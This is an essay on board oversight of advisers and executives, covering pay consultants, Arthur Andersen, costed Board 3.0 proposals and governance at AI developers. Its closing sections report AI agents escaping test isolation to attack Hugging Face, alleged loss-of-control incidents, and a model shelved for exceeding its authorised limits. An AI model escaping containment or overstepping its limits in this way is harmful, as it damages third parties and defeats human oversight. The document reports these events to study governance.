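In December 2009 the SEC adopted a rule aimed at cross-selling, which took effect at the end of February 2010. A company that bought more than $120,000 of other services from its pay consultant had to disclose the fees for both the pay advice and the other services. Companies that bought only pay advice from their consultant did not have to disclose the fees. Some consultants had foreseen the result. *Pay Pals Face Fresh Fire Concerning Conflicts; Congress May Seek SEC Action* (Nash, 2007) reported their view that disclosure could force large firms to sell their pay businesses or lead partners to start their own firms.

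*New Evidence on Compensation Consultants and CEO Pay*, by Chu, Faasse and Rau, uses data for 2006 to 2012 to show that the largest multi-service firms spun off pay consulting businesses run by former senior partners. Specialists' share of the market rose from 47% to 62% in 2010 and reached 79% in 2012. Many companies no longer had the cross-selling conflict, at least formally.

Yet companies that moved to specialists paid their chief executives 9.7% more at the median than similar companies that stayed with multi-service firms. Managers also became more likely to hire their own consultant in addition to the board's. When only the board had a consultant, median pay was 12.9% lower than at similar companies where management had one too. A second consultant gives the chief executive expert arguments to present to the committee, and the committee's consultant may then find it easier to compromise.

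In the published version of *Do compensation consultants enable higher CEO pay*, Chu and colleagues describe the rule as separating two kinds of company. A company that had used its consultant honestly could stay with a multi-service firm and publish the fees. One that had used its consultant to justify excessive pay had more reason to switch to a specialist, because it would then have nothing to disclose. They conclude that "not all specialist consultants are guardians of shareholder value". The companies that switched still paid more, which is the best evidence that some boards choose advisers who will support high pay.

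CPA Practice Advisor (2020) describes another test, a study of the fees that 313 large companies disclosed over the five years after the rule. The researchers estimated a normal fee for each company, because complicated companies pay more for advice whether or not it is sound. Chacon and colleagues report that the study found higher pay where consultants' fees were higher. The study covers only companies that reported their fees, so it leaves out many that switched to specialists to avoid reporting them.

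The SEC's 2012 rules require compensation committees to consider an adviser's independence, but most of the market had already moved to specialists by then. The rules' effect is hard to isolate because they applied from 2013, soon after shareholders of US public companies began voting on executives' pay in 2011. A fall in pay after 2012 could be due to either change, or to neither.

### When boards dismiss their consultants

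Chacon and colleagues studied which consultants lose their clients, using 6,230 yearly observations of companies in the S&P 500 and the mid-sized S&P 400 from 2007 to 2014. More than one company in five changed its consultant each year. The researchers estimated what each chief executive should have earned and treated the difference between that estimate and actual pay as the consultant's error.

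Boards were more likely to dismiss a consultant after a large error, especially when the chief executive had been overpaid. Overpaid chief executives' pay fell by about $213,700 after the board changed consultants. New consultants were also less likely to add highly paid executives to the comparison group, the kind of substitution that had raised the benchmark from $10 million to $11 million. Across more than 20,000 director elections, directors won more votes after their board replaced the consultant of an overpaid chief executive.

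The link between overpayment and dismissal was weaker where the chief executive was powerful or the board monitored poorly. A consultant's hope of repeat business can therefore help or harm shareholders, depending on who decides whether to rehire the consultant.

Chu and colleagues had instead found that consultants were less likely to lose a client after the chief executive's pay went up. The two studies measure different things, because pay can rise for good reasons, such as a profitable year, and Chacon and colleagues count only the part that they cannot explain by such reasons. They also describe an earlier study of large British companies, which found that after a company switched consultants, total pay did not change but salaries rose and pay became less risky. This suggests that some executives had looked for a consultant who would give more favorable advice.

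None of these researchers could see what the consultants recommended. A committee might ignore sensible advice, anger shareholders by paying too much, and then dismiss the consultant to show that it had acted. Chacon and colleagues used changes in the regional cost of living, which shift the appropriate level of pay, to reduce the risk that something else explained the dismissals. That supports the link between overpayment and dismissal but does not show whether the consultant or the committee was at fault.

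Competition for repeat business helps keep pay advisers honest partly because pay is public. Directors can compare a chief executive's pay with competitors' within a year, and shareholders can vote against the directors. Without comparable public figures on safety, competition is likely to do less to keep safety advisers honest.

### The partner's pay at Arthur Andersen

An adviser's independence also depends on how its firm pays its people. Partners at Arthur Andersen, whose pay depended on keeping their clients, could overrule the firm's national office. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. The following year Enron complained about Carl Bass, a partner in the national office who had objected to some of its accounting, and Andersen took him off Enron matters.

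Auditors' consulting fees attracted most of the criticism, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. But a partner who risked losing a $25 million audit already had a strong reason to give way to the client. Carter and her co-authors note that, with one exception, the research they reviewed had not shown that selling other services affects auditors' independence. The Republican staff rejected the comparison between auditors and pay consultants, and pointed out that the SEC had done the same in 2006. The two roles do differ, because investors rely directly on an auditor's signature, whereas a committee can reject a consultant's advice. But the pressure on the individual is similar. Towers Perrin's new consultant, who had to bring in $750,000 of revenue, would not want to lose a client over one recommendation.

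### Four questions about any adviser

Whether an adviser is a pay consultant, an engineering firm or a company that tests AI models, directors should ask who selects the adviser, who pays it, what else it sells to the company, and who can end its contract.

| | Arthur Andersen at Enron | Multi-service pay consultant in 2006 | Specialist pay consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the adviser | In practice, managers | Usually the committee | Usually the committee |
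| Who pays | The company, with managers' approval | The company, with executives controlling the fees for other work | The company, at a rate set by the committee |
| What else the adviser sells | Consulting, worth $27 million in 2000 | Benefits and other services, worth $2.3 million on average | Nothing |
| Who can end the contract | In practice, managers | The committee for pay advice, executives for the rest | The committee, unless a powerful chief executive influences it |

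The company always pays the adviser, so directors need to know who approves the invoices. When directors ask about the adviser's other services, they should also ask what work the firm hopes to win and whether the people doing the review will earn more if the firm wins it.

A specialist consultant does well on all four questions, yet companies that switched to specialists paid more. The test can show whether an adviser depends on managers, but not whether the directors want one who will agree with them. Directors could make such a preference harder to hide by recording who suggested each candidate, whether the chief executive met that candidate and why the committee rejected the others. A new director or a large shareholder could then check these records.

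A long contract helps protect an adviser from being dismissed by managers. BP's safety expert, Duane Wilson, had a term of at least five years, so managers could not easily get rid of him after an unwelcome report. But a long contract also ties a committee to an adviser who turns out to be lax, and Chacon and colleagues' findings suggest that the threat of dismissal does some good. One compromise would be a three-year term that only the committee can end and that the company cannot renew. The adviser would have no hope of repeat business, but the committee would lose the adviser's experience, as boards do with term limits for 3.0 directors.

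Suppose the chemical company's safety committee wants to hire an engineering firm to test the valves, but the firm also earns $4 million a year designing pipework for the same plants, under contracts with the head of operations. Even though the committee selects the firm, approves its fee and can end the review, it should not sign once it learns of the other work. It could look for a firm with no other contracts at the plants, but in a specialised industry most of the engineers who know the valves well enough to test them may already work for the company or its competitors. The committee might then have to accept a firm with a smaller conflict, publish what the company pays that firm for all its work, and have a second firm repeat some of the tests.

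## Cost, collegiality and the line between overseeing and managing

A company could avoid the conflicts of interest that many advisers have by employing its own analysts and putting a few well-paid directors in charge of them, as under Board 3.0. Critics of staffed boards worry about the expense and about dividing the directors into two classes. They also fear that directors with their own staff would drift into management, and that chief executives would tell them less.

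### What a small office would cost

Gilson and Gordon concede that Board 3.0 "will be costly to implement" but do not estimate the cost. The budget below covers three 3.0 directors and five analysts, and all its prices are assumptions. The directors receive three times the average pay of an S&P 500 director because mid-career people who could work in private equity are unlikely to come for an ordinary fee, though some would want much more than triple.

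| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three 3.0 directors | $1 million each, mostly in long-term shares | $3.0 million |
| Five analysts | $400,000 each, including overheads | $2.0 million |
| Outside consultants | One or two projects | $1.0 million |
| Employees' time answering the analysts | 2,500 hours at $200 | $0.5 million |
| Total | | $6.5 million |

Eleven ordinary outside directors cost about $3.7 million a year at average pay, so the additions would raise the total to about $10.2 million. How much that matters depends on the size of the company. The next table assumes that companies earn 10% of revenue as profit and are worth 15 times their profit. The extra $6.5 million a year is equivalent to paying $65 million today, if the company discounts future costs at 10% and ignores tax.

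| Revenue | Profit | Budget as a share of profit | Rise in company value needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $20 million | 33% | 22% |
| $2 billion | $200 million | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| $20 billion | $2 billion | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The smallest company could not afford the $6.5 million budget. Even one 3.0 director at $500,000 and two analysts would cost 6.5% of its profit. JPMorgan Chase had revenue of $115.6 billion in 2019, or about $6.5 million every half hour. Five analysts could examine very little of a bank with almost 257,000 employees, but 50 analysts would raise the budget to only $29 million, or 0.025% of revenue.

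Gilson and Gordon reply that the model is optional, so only companies that expect to gain need pay for it, and that a better strategy could more than make up for any friction with managers. The argument about money is convincing for large companies. It is harder to know whether the model has paid off, because a $20 billion company's value moves by more than 0.2% on most days for unrelated reasons.

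### Two kinds of director on one board

At a 2021 conference on Board 3.0, organised by Columbia Law School professors and transcribed in the Journal of Applied Corporate Finance, Merck's lead director, Les Brun, said that activists' directors come to meetings "infinitely better prepared" than their colleagues. He said ordinary directors should demand more resources too. Stephen Fraidin, a corporate lawyer, recalled that managers used to resist having hedge fund partners on the board, some saying they did not want the funds to have an advantage over the other directors. He once persuaded a client to ask the funds to give their research to every director, "putting everybody on an equal footing".

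Board 3.0 would create a similar inequality on purpose. Suppose a board has a chief executive, 11 ordinary outside directors and three 3.0 directors. If the ordinary directors assume that the 3.0 directors have checked everything, three people will in effect decide the strategy. Walker saw this kind of problem at British banks, where directors with financial experience reassured their colleagues too much. If the ordinary directors resent the newcomers, the 3.0 directors may have the best evidence and still lose by 12 votes to three.

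Fraidin's remedy would help with both problems, because the strategic analysis office could send its papers to all the directors and answer questions from any of them. Boards already cope with some inequality in knowledge, since audit committee members know more about the accounts than their colleagues do. Sandra Wijnberg, who chaired two audit committees, argued that committees can make the whole board better informed if its members are willing to engage in "constructive conflict".

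Sharing papers would not remove the difference in pay. But a 3.0 director who earned $1 million for 1,000 hours would make $1,000 an hour, slightly less than the $1,100 an hour that an ordinary director makes for 300 hours. Colleagues may accept higher pay more easily if it reflects more work rather than higher status, so the company should publish directors' hours as well as their pay.

Losing some harmony may also be worthwhile. Brun used "collegial" to describe boards that meet occasionally to congratulate themselves on how well the company is doing. When he first joined a public company's board, he was shocked by how few subjects his colleagues thought important enough to challenge managers on.

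Too much friction also does harm. Yvonne Hao, who has been both a chief executive and a director, called the exhaustion that a hostile or inattentive board leaves behind the "vampire effect." Brian Murphy suggested that directors and managers agree on the three or four things that matter most. A Strategy Review Committee could settle these priorities with managers at the start of each year, which would also stop its analysts from sending managers a stream of unrelated questions.

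### Who is running the company

Edward Rock, the New York University law professor, told the conference that Arthur Goldberg's proposal for a board staff drew a classic objection, which Melvin Eisenberg discussed in his book. An outside director with a staff may become an insider and duplicate the executives' work, or may become "an alternative center of power", leaving nobody sure who is running the company.

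Suppose the Strategy Review Committee at the company that wants to build a secret medical scanner persuades the board to release the money in stages, on conditions that the 3.0 directors have drafted. Two years later the prototype is late. The 3.0 directors must judge a plan that is partly their own, and the managers can say they did what the committee asked. Meanwhile, the head of products has asked an engineer to finish the prototype, an analyst has asked her to update the forecast, and she does not know which to do first.

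Wijnberg thought a director could know a company well and still stay "eyes on but hands off". She said this knowledge helps directors ask better questions and act faster when necessary, so long as it does not lead to "useless meddling". Brun was also firm that directors are "not there to manage".

Those are good habits, but a company could also write rules that let analysts read data and ask questions but not tell anyone to change a plan. Only the full board would make such decisions, and it would instruct only the chief executive. The engineer would then know that the prototype comes first unless her own manager says otherwise.

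Stopping directors from judging their own work is harder. If three 3.0 directors each serve six years and one joins every two years, the newest could lead the review of any strategy the others helped shape. She would not have to admit a mistake of her own, though she would still have to criticise her colleagues.

Private equity boards worry less about the line between overseeing and managing because the owner bears the result no matter who made the decision. Murphy described his job as a bridge between the managers and the board, and he was sometimes also a director. Shareholders of a public company do not take part in board decisions, so they need to know whether to blame the chief executive or the directors when a strategy fails.

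### Why a chief executive may tell a tough board less

A board both advises and monitors the chief executive. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2005) use a mathematical model to show how these two jobs can conflict.

In the model, the company must choose one project, and the chief executive often has information that the directors lack about which options are realistic. He decides whether to share it. If the directors have the information, they can work out which project is best for shareholders; otherwise they have no useful advice to give.

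The directors then decide how hard to monitor the chief executive, which in the model means how hard they try to take control of the choice of project. If they fail, he picks the project after hearing their advice, which they may slant because they know he wants something different.

The chief executive likes advice because it helps him avoid a bad project. But the project he prefers differs somewhat from the one that is best for shareholders, and he values being in charge. An informed board monitors harder because it can choose a better project if it takes over. Sharing information therefore brings him better advice but also a greater risk of losing control. Independent directors monitor harder still because their careers do not depend on him, and once a board is independent enough, he stops telling it what he knows.

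Adams and Ferreira derive an exact threshold. Let *A* be the chief executive's expected error if he chooses without advice, *B* his smaller error with advice, and *V* the value he places on control, all in the same units. If *V* is greater than *B*, he shares his information only when the board's independence, on a scale from 0 to 1, is no higher than:

(*A* − *B*) ÷ (*B* × (*V* − *B*))

Suppose the shareholders' best project lies between 0 and 1, and the chief executive always wants one 0.05 lower. In the model, *A* is one-twelfth (about 0.083) and *B* is then about 0.016. If he values control at 8.5, the threshold is about 0.5, and he will tell a fully independent board nothing. When only he has the information, the shareholders are better off with a half-independent board, which monitors less. Their expected loss is 0.018, compared with 0.086 under a fully independent board.

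This result holds only if the chief executive values control highly. With the same gap between his preferences and the shareholders', he would share information even with a fully independent board unless he valued control at more than about 4.2, or 50 times the error he risks by choosing without advice. That threshold falls as the gap widens, so a chief executive is most likely to withhold information when the board has most reason to check on him.

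Board 3.0 could make the chief executive more or less willing to share information with the board. Analysts make monitoring easier, which in the model has the same effect as greater independence and gives him a reason to withhold information. But they may also find the information without his help, and he gains nothing by hiding what the directors already know. Analysts can get sales figures and engineers' reports from the company's systems, but they can't easily get his private view of whether a competitor would agree to a merger.

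Adams and Ferreira also find that the conflict between monitoring and advising disappears when different people do each. In a two-tier system like Germany's, a supervisory board can monitor while another body advises, and they suggest that audit committees create some of this separation on a single board. The Strategy Review Committee would combine the two roles, because the directors who discuss strategy with the chief executive would also help decide whether he keeps his job.

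In *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, Adams (2009) looked for signs of this conflict in a 2005 survey of directors and chief executives of listed Swedish companies, which drew 628 replies. Directors who said they mainly monitored managers felt they took less part in boardroom discussion. Directors whom the chief executive often asked for advice felt better informed and more active.

The answers fit the model, but the chief executive may simply ask for advice from people he already trusts. Directors also agreed, on average, that they received enough information. This is only partly reassuring, because a director may not know what managers have left out.

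Baldenius and Meng (2010) find in a later model, *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, that powerful chief executives who nominate directors may want more monitoring than shareholders do. Rules that strengthen boards' compliance role could then do harm at the companies with the worst conflicts between managers and shareholders. They also show that a chief executive may protect his position by choosing complex projects that he understands much better than the board. Gilson and Gordon recommend Board 3.0 for complex companies, but these models suggest that shareholders should ask whether the company needed to be so complex.

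### What heavily monitoring boards gain and lose

Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2010), in *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring*, studied S&P 1500 companies from 1998 to 2006. They classed a board as monitoring-intensive if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of the audit, compensation and nominating committees.

These boards were better at oversight. They were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor results, they gave executives less pay beyond what the researchers considered normal, and their companies' accounts depended less on managers' discretion.

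But the companies did worse at acquisitions, took longer to complete them, spent less on research and development, and received lower-quality patents. Faleye and colleagues think that a chief executive needs to feel the board's support before risking an expensive experiment. Their published article, *The costs of intense board monitoring* (2011), also reports "greater managerial myopia", the short-sightedness that Board 3.0 is supposed to prevent.

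The companies with monitoring-intensive boards were also worth less on average, as measured by Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. The loss in value was greater at companies that needed more advice. That should worry supporters of Board 3.0, who have such companies in mind.

The study does not show why advice suffered. One possibility is distrust, as in Adams and Ferreira's model. Another is that directors who sat on two or three committees had no time left for strategy. Faleye and colleagues called the directors "overburdened" in the subtitle of their 2009 draft, *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg*. Analysts who question the chief executive's plans could make any distrust worse. If the problem is overwork, analysts would help, and so would Board 3.0's division of labour, which leaves the compliance committees to the ordinary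 directors.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. Poor performance may lead a company to put its independent directors on more committees and to cut research, and it may also lower the company's value. The larger losses at companies with high advising needs fit the researchers' explanation but don't rule out this one.

MIT Sloan's *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight* reports that the share of independent directors sitting on more than one committee rose from 48% in 2000 to 61% in 2011. Boards had given the same directors more work without much help to do it.

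### The case for modest reform

Ordinary boards may already be changing enough that they don't need a new kind of director. Stevelman and Haan (2020), in *Boards in Information Governance*, describe a two-decade shift away from the monitoring board. Laws, committee charters and investors have drawn directors into financial reporting, risk management and legal compliance. They argue that this work teaches directors enough about the company to help shape its strategy. They complain that academic reformers still assume boards are "informationally captured and largely passive".

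Stevelman and Haan also reject the idea that compliance competes with strategy for directors' attention. Wijnberg's experience supports them. She said audit committees had moved from compliance to reviewing risks across the business, including strategy and technology, and that these reviews led boards to examine the most serious risks in depth. Committees could usually hire outside help under their charters, and the best did so without waiting for a crisis. Some of her boards met promising younger managers without senior executives present.

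Gabrielle Sulzberger denied that compliance had crowded out everything else. She also thought that a trusting relationship with senior managers gave public company directors very good information, though of a different kind from an activist's report. Hao disagreed about how much time compliance takes, but her board responded by adding one day to its next meeting for long-term strategy. An extra eight-hour day for 11 directors costs about $100,000 at their average hourly pay, less than 2% of the $6.5 million budget.

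A board should probably try these cheaper changes before it hires 3.0 directors, especially at a company with a simple business. Their shared weakness is that directors still rely on what the company's managers record and choose to discuss. Fraidin pointed out that boards become well informed when they consider a merger because they hire bankers and lawyers to study it. Boards don't get that help with most other decisions.

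Stevelman and Haan acknowledge that it is unclear whether boards will demand and obtain the information they should have. Better reporting systems will help only if their figures are sound. Even if the chemical company's directors had received the 96% inspection rate daily instead of every two months, it would still have left out the inspections that managers had postponed.

### When the task is checking safety

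The cost objection changes when the board's staff check safety, because the existing safety committee could supervise them and the company would not need 3.0 directors. Two analysts at $400,000 each and one outside engineering review at $300,000 would cost $1.1 million a year. That is about 0.6% of profit for the company with $2 billion in revenue, but 5.5% for the one with $200 million. Danger does not shrink in proportion to revenue, so a small chemical company may need the work as much as a large one and be much less able to pay for it.

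The company's value is also not enough to judge whether the expense is worthwhile, because much of the harm from an explosion would fall on the plant's neighbours. A board that cares only about the share price could reasonably refuse to hire the analysts, even if the neighbours would gladly have paid for them.

Collegiality is less of a problem. Directors can usually agree on how many inspections took place on time, even though they may disagree for years about whether a scanner will sell. The safety committee's members would earn about the same as their colleagues, and their extra knowledge would be similar to audit committee members' knowledge of the accounts.

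Board staff who only count inspections are not managing the plant. The line between overseeing and managing becomes less clear when they recommend something. If an analyst tells a plant manager that a repaired unit is safe to restart and it then explodes, the manager will say that the board approved the restart. Staff should therefore report what they find and leave the decision to restart with the managers. If they see an immediate danger, they should tell the plant manager at once and the committee chair the same day. Nobody who helped write a safety procedure should later check whether it works.

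For safety, the most serious objection is that the chief executive may withhold information. In Adams and Ferreira's model, he shares what he knows with the board in return for advice. The less useful he expects that advice to be, the less independent a board must be for him to share information with it. He may expect little useful advice from people who check inspection records, and if he expects almost none, he will volunteer nothing to a board with any independence. A safety committee therefore cannot rely on him to volunteer information, and its staff need direct access to company records.

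That access covers only what employees have written down. If engineers expect the board's staff to read every message, some will stop putting their doubts in writing, and the staff will hear of those doubts only if the engineers confide in them.

The losses that Faleye and colleagues found in acquisitions and innovation would probably be small if the staff checked only routine operations. The losses could be larger when a new product is itself the hazard, because every extra test delays it. The chief executive may then see the safety staff as opponents of the strategy.

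Separating advice from checking would reduce the temptation to hide things, but it could also leave the safety committee out of important discussions. In Adams's study of Swedish directors, those who mainly monitored felt less involved in the boardroom. The chemical company's safety committee might hear about a new plant only after the board had approved the design, when changing a valve or moving a storage tank costs far more. Its members should join the full board's early discussions of new plants, while the staff who will later inspect them stay out of the design work.

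## What the boards of AI developers have now

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and their main hazard is the new product. Waiting for more tests may let a competitor release first, so directors need good information about safety just when managers are in a hurry. The best documented case is OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive because it did not trust what he told it. Two state attorneys general later set conditions on how the company governs itself.

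### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a business, and its investors, including Microsoft, had no vote on the board. On 17 November that year four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving hardly any details.

Helen Toner, one of the four directors, gave some details in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

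One employee working for the board could have learned about ChatGPT from the launch schedule and about the fund from its registration papers. Judging the safety processes would have taken technical skill, which the board had because Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a director. The outside directors lacked a way to investigate the chief executive without relying on people who worked for him. Sutskever testified in 2025, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, that he had written them a 52-page memo about Altman. Most of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

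OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct had not required it. ChatGPT had also looked like a minor launch, a "research preview" built on a model that customers could already use. These facts weaken any suggestion that Altman hid a known danger, but the directors still learned of the launch too late to ask about it.

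The dismissal lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated Altman and lost most of its members. The directors had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive, which made a difference to private equity boards in eastern Europe, but they could not use it successfully when nearly all the employees opposed them. Independent board staff would not have removed the threat to leave, but they might have given the directors evidence to publish, and some employees might then have hesitated.

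### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to make recommendations. One of its four members was Altman (OpenAI, 2024), so the chief executive was helping to oversee himself. He left that September, when the committee became a standing oversight body under Zico Kolter.

Kolter is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and runs its machine learning department. He researches AI safety and how to make models withstand attacks, so he can follow a technical argument better than most outside directors, but running a department is a full-time job. The other committee members in 2025 were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive.

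The committee's information comes mostly from the company. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model and would keep receiving technical reports on current and future models, including reports from monitoring after release. Committee members would also have regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. Talking to the people who do the tests is better than reading reports, as the comparison of private equity and listed boards suggested, but those people still depend on OpenAI's executives for pay and promotion.

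Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that the committee's concerns covered "the entire spectrum of safety", from weapons of mass destruction to chatbot users' mental health. The committee can halt a release, but Kolter declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, reviewed the plan for about a year and let it go ahead in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired her own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the plan (Delaware News, 2025). Few board committees could get that much outside help against a chief executive's wishes.

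OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, OpenAI Group, by appointing and removing its directors. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put the Foundation's stake at about 26%, then worth $130 billion. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the safety committee of the Foundation's board can "oversee and review" the development of OpenAI's technology and stop the release of a product.

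The California Attorney General (2025) obtained a written undertaking that the company's directors will consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders, when they decide on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring plans, counts 20 concessions in the two states' agreements and considers this the most important. The rule still leaves room for other bad reasons to release a model. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and executives can argue that this requires OpenAI to get there before less careful rivals.

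Delaware's conditions deal more directly with information. The committee's chair must not be a director of the company, but may observe all meetings of its board and board committees, and receives the same information as its directors, along with other safety material. The Foundation also gets continuing operational support and access to the company's models, research and employees. These rights are useful, and wider than any that US law gives a safety committee. But none of the announced conditions gives the committee its own analysts or a budget it can spend without asking permission.

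The conditions also required less overlap between the two boards. When the restructuring took effect, the Foundation and the company had nearly the same directors, so the directors were mostly overseeing themselves. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who were not on the company's board. The consumer advocate Robert Weissman still called the nonprofit's control "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The attorneys general kept some leverage through regular meetings with the Foundation's board and with senior staff.

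### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He helped develop the method of training models on human feedback and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Delaware required the Foundation to have two directors who are not also directors of the company, and Christiano and Kolter meet that requirement.

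Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. An observer hears what managers tell the directors and can usually ask questions, but does not owe the company's shareholders a director's duties. The seat does not give him a Delaware director's legal right to inspect the company's records. His access to the company depends on the Foundation's agreements and on what the executives think he needs.

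He also still works for the government as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusals keep him from testing OpenAI's models for the government while overseeing the company for the Foundation, and from evaluating its competitors' models. They don't limit his work for the committee, but the government can no longer use one of its best-known experts for that work.

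In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gives his reasons for joining. He estimates a 4% risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI within a year and 15% within three years, though he does not claim that a precise model produced the figures. He thinks the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and says outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A director who joins with these views will probably question management's reassurances.

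Neither his statement nor the Foundation's announcement mentions his hours, his pay or any staff. His hours and pay may become public later, because US charities list each director's average weekly hours and pay in their tax returns, which they often file many months after the year ends.

If all four members from 2025 are still serving, there are five with Christiano. At the 300 hours a year that ordinary US directors report, they would work 1,500 hours in total, less than one full-time employee. Kolter probably works more than 300 hours, but even twice the total would be only a year and a half of one person's full-time work. In that time the members have to cover every model and every safety and security practice at OpenAI.

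### The tests that escaped

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. AI agents are programs that use a model and software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. The attack happened during a test of hacking skills and lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that the models had got round the controls meant to isolate them from the internet.

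Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the Foundation and the company in November. He alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 to the public. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem at every major AI laboratory (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

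It is not public how many of the 80 incidents the safety committee knew about. If its members heard of all of them and did nothing else for a year, they could have spent about 19 hours on each. Members who heard of only 27 would have been no better informed than a newspaper reader. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting.

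The committee's strongest power, blocking a release, would not have stopped the attack, because OpenAI was still testing these models and had not released at least one of them. BP's safety expert had a similar gap in his remit, which covered refineries but not drilling. OpenAI's committee does have the right to review how the company develops models, so it could have asked how the tests kept agents off the internet. But companies start tests far more often than they release products, and a part-time committee cannot review every test. Board staff could check whether a sample of tests were properly isolated, without waiting for a launch.

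### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This looks like the kind of decision a safety committee is meant to make.

It is not clear that the committee made the decision to hold the model back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, confirms that the company held it back but does not say who decided. It says that an internal advisory group may review such decisions and that the committee oversees them. Under the 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, the advisory group makes recommendations, the chief executive or someone he designates decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

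The committee is usually, and accurately, described as having the final say, but releases do not need its approval in the way that a merger needs a board's vote. Under the 2025 rules, a release goes ahead unless the committee learns of a problem and objects, so its power depends on the information it has.

OpenAI may have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the committee stepped in, because the committee warned executives and they acted first, or because executives decided on their own. The last explanation would reflect well on the executives but would not be evidence about the board. OpenAI could clarify this without revealing technical secrets by publishing, for each major model, the date the committee first saw the test results and whether it asked for changes.

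### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation, but it tried to solve a different problem, that of who chooses the directors. In 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees own no shares themselves. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets the trustees elect some of the directors at first and a majority over time. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

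Gilson and Kraakman proposed professional directors who would depend on investors for their seats, whereas Anthropic's directors increasingly depend on trustees who have nothing to gain from a high share price. This addresses the board's motivation but does little by itself to keep the board informed. The trustees must receive notice of certain major corporate decisions, but their main job is to select directors, not to examine models. The first five trustees also had demanding jobs elsewhere. They included the heads of the research organisation RAND and of two global health charities, as well as Christiano, who left when he joined the government in 2024.

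The Trust's independence is also limited because a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. Trustees would have to consider the possibility of such a change before using their votes against the company's biggest investors.

Anthropic's executives make day-to-day decisions. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for testing and securing models, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. The board had to approve changes to the policy, after consulting the Trust.

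### Google, Meta and xAI

The boards of Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, oversee advertising, phones, data centres and much else, so they must divide their attention between AI safety and every other risk. Google relies largely on councils of its own managers and researchers to review dangerous capabilities in its models. Alphabet's board leaves risk oversight mainly to its audit and compliance committee. In 2024 a shareholder proposed adding AI oversight to that committee's charter, and the board recommended voting against the proposal.

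Because Alphabet is a listed company, adding AI safety to its audit committee's duties would let that committee hire engineers at the company's expense. The law gives OpenAI's safety committee no such right.

Meta has already tried something like the reform that AI companies are now discussing. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, ordered it to create an independent privacy committee of the board. An outside assessor must report to the committee every quarter, and only a supermajority of the board can remove the committee's members. But the order binds Meta only on privacy. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chair and holds about three-fifths of the shareholder votes, so on other subjects directors who want to restrain him have to persuade him.

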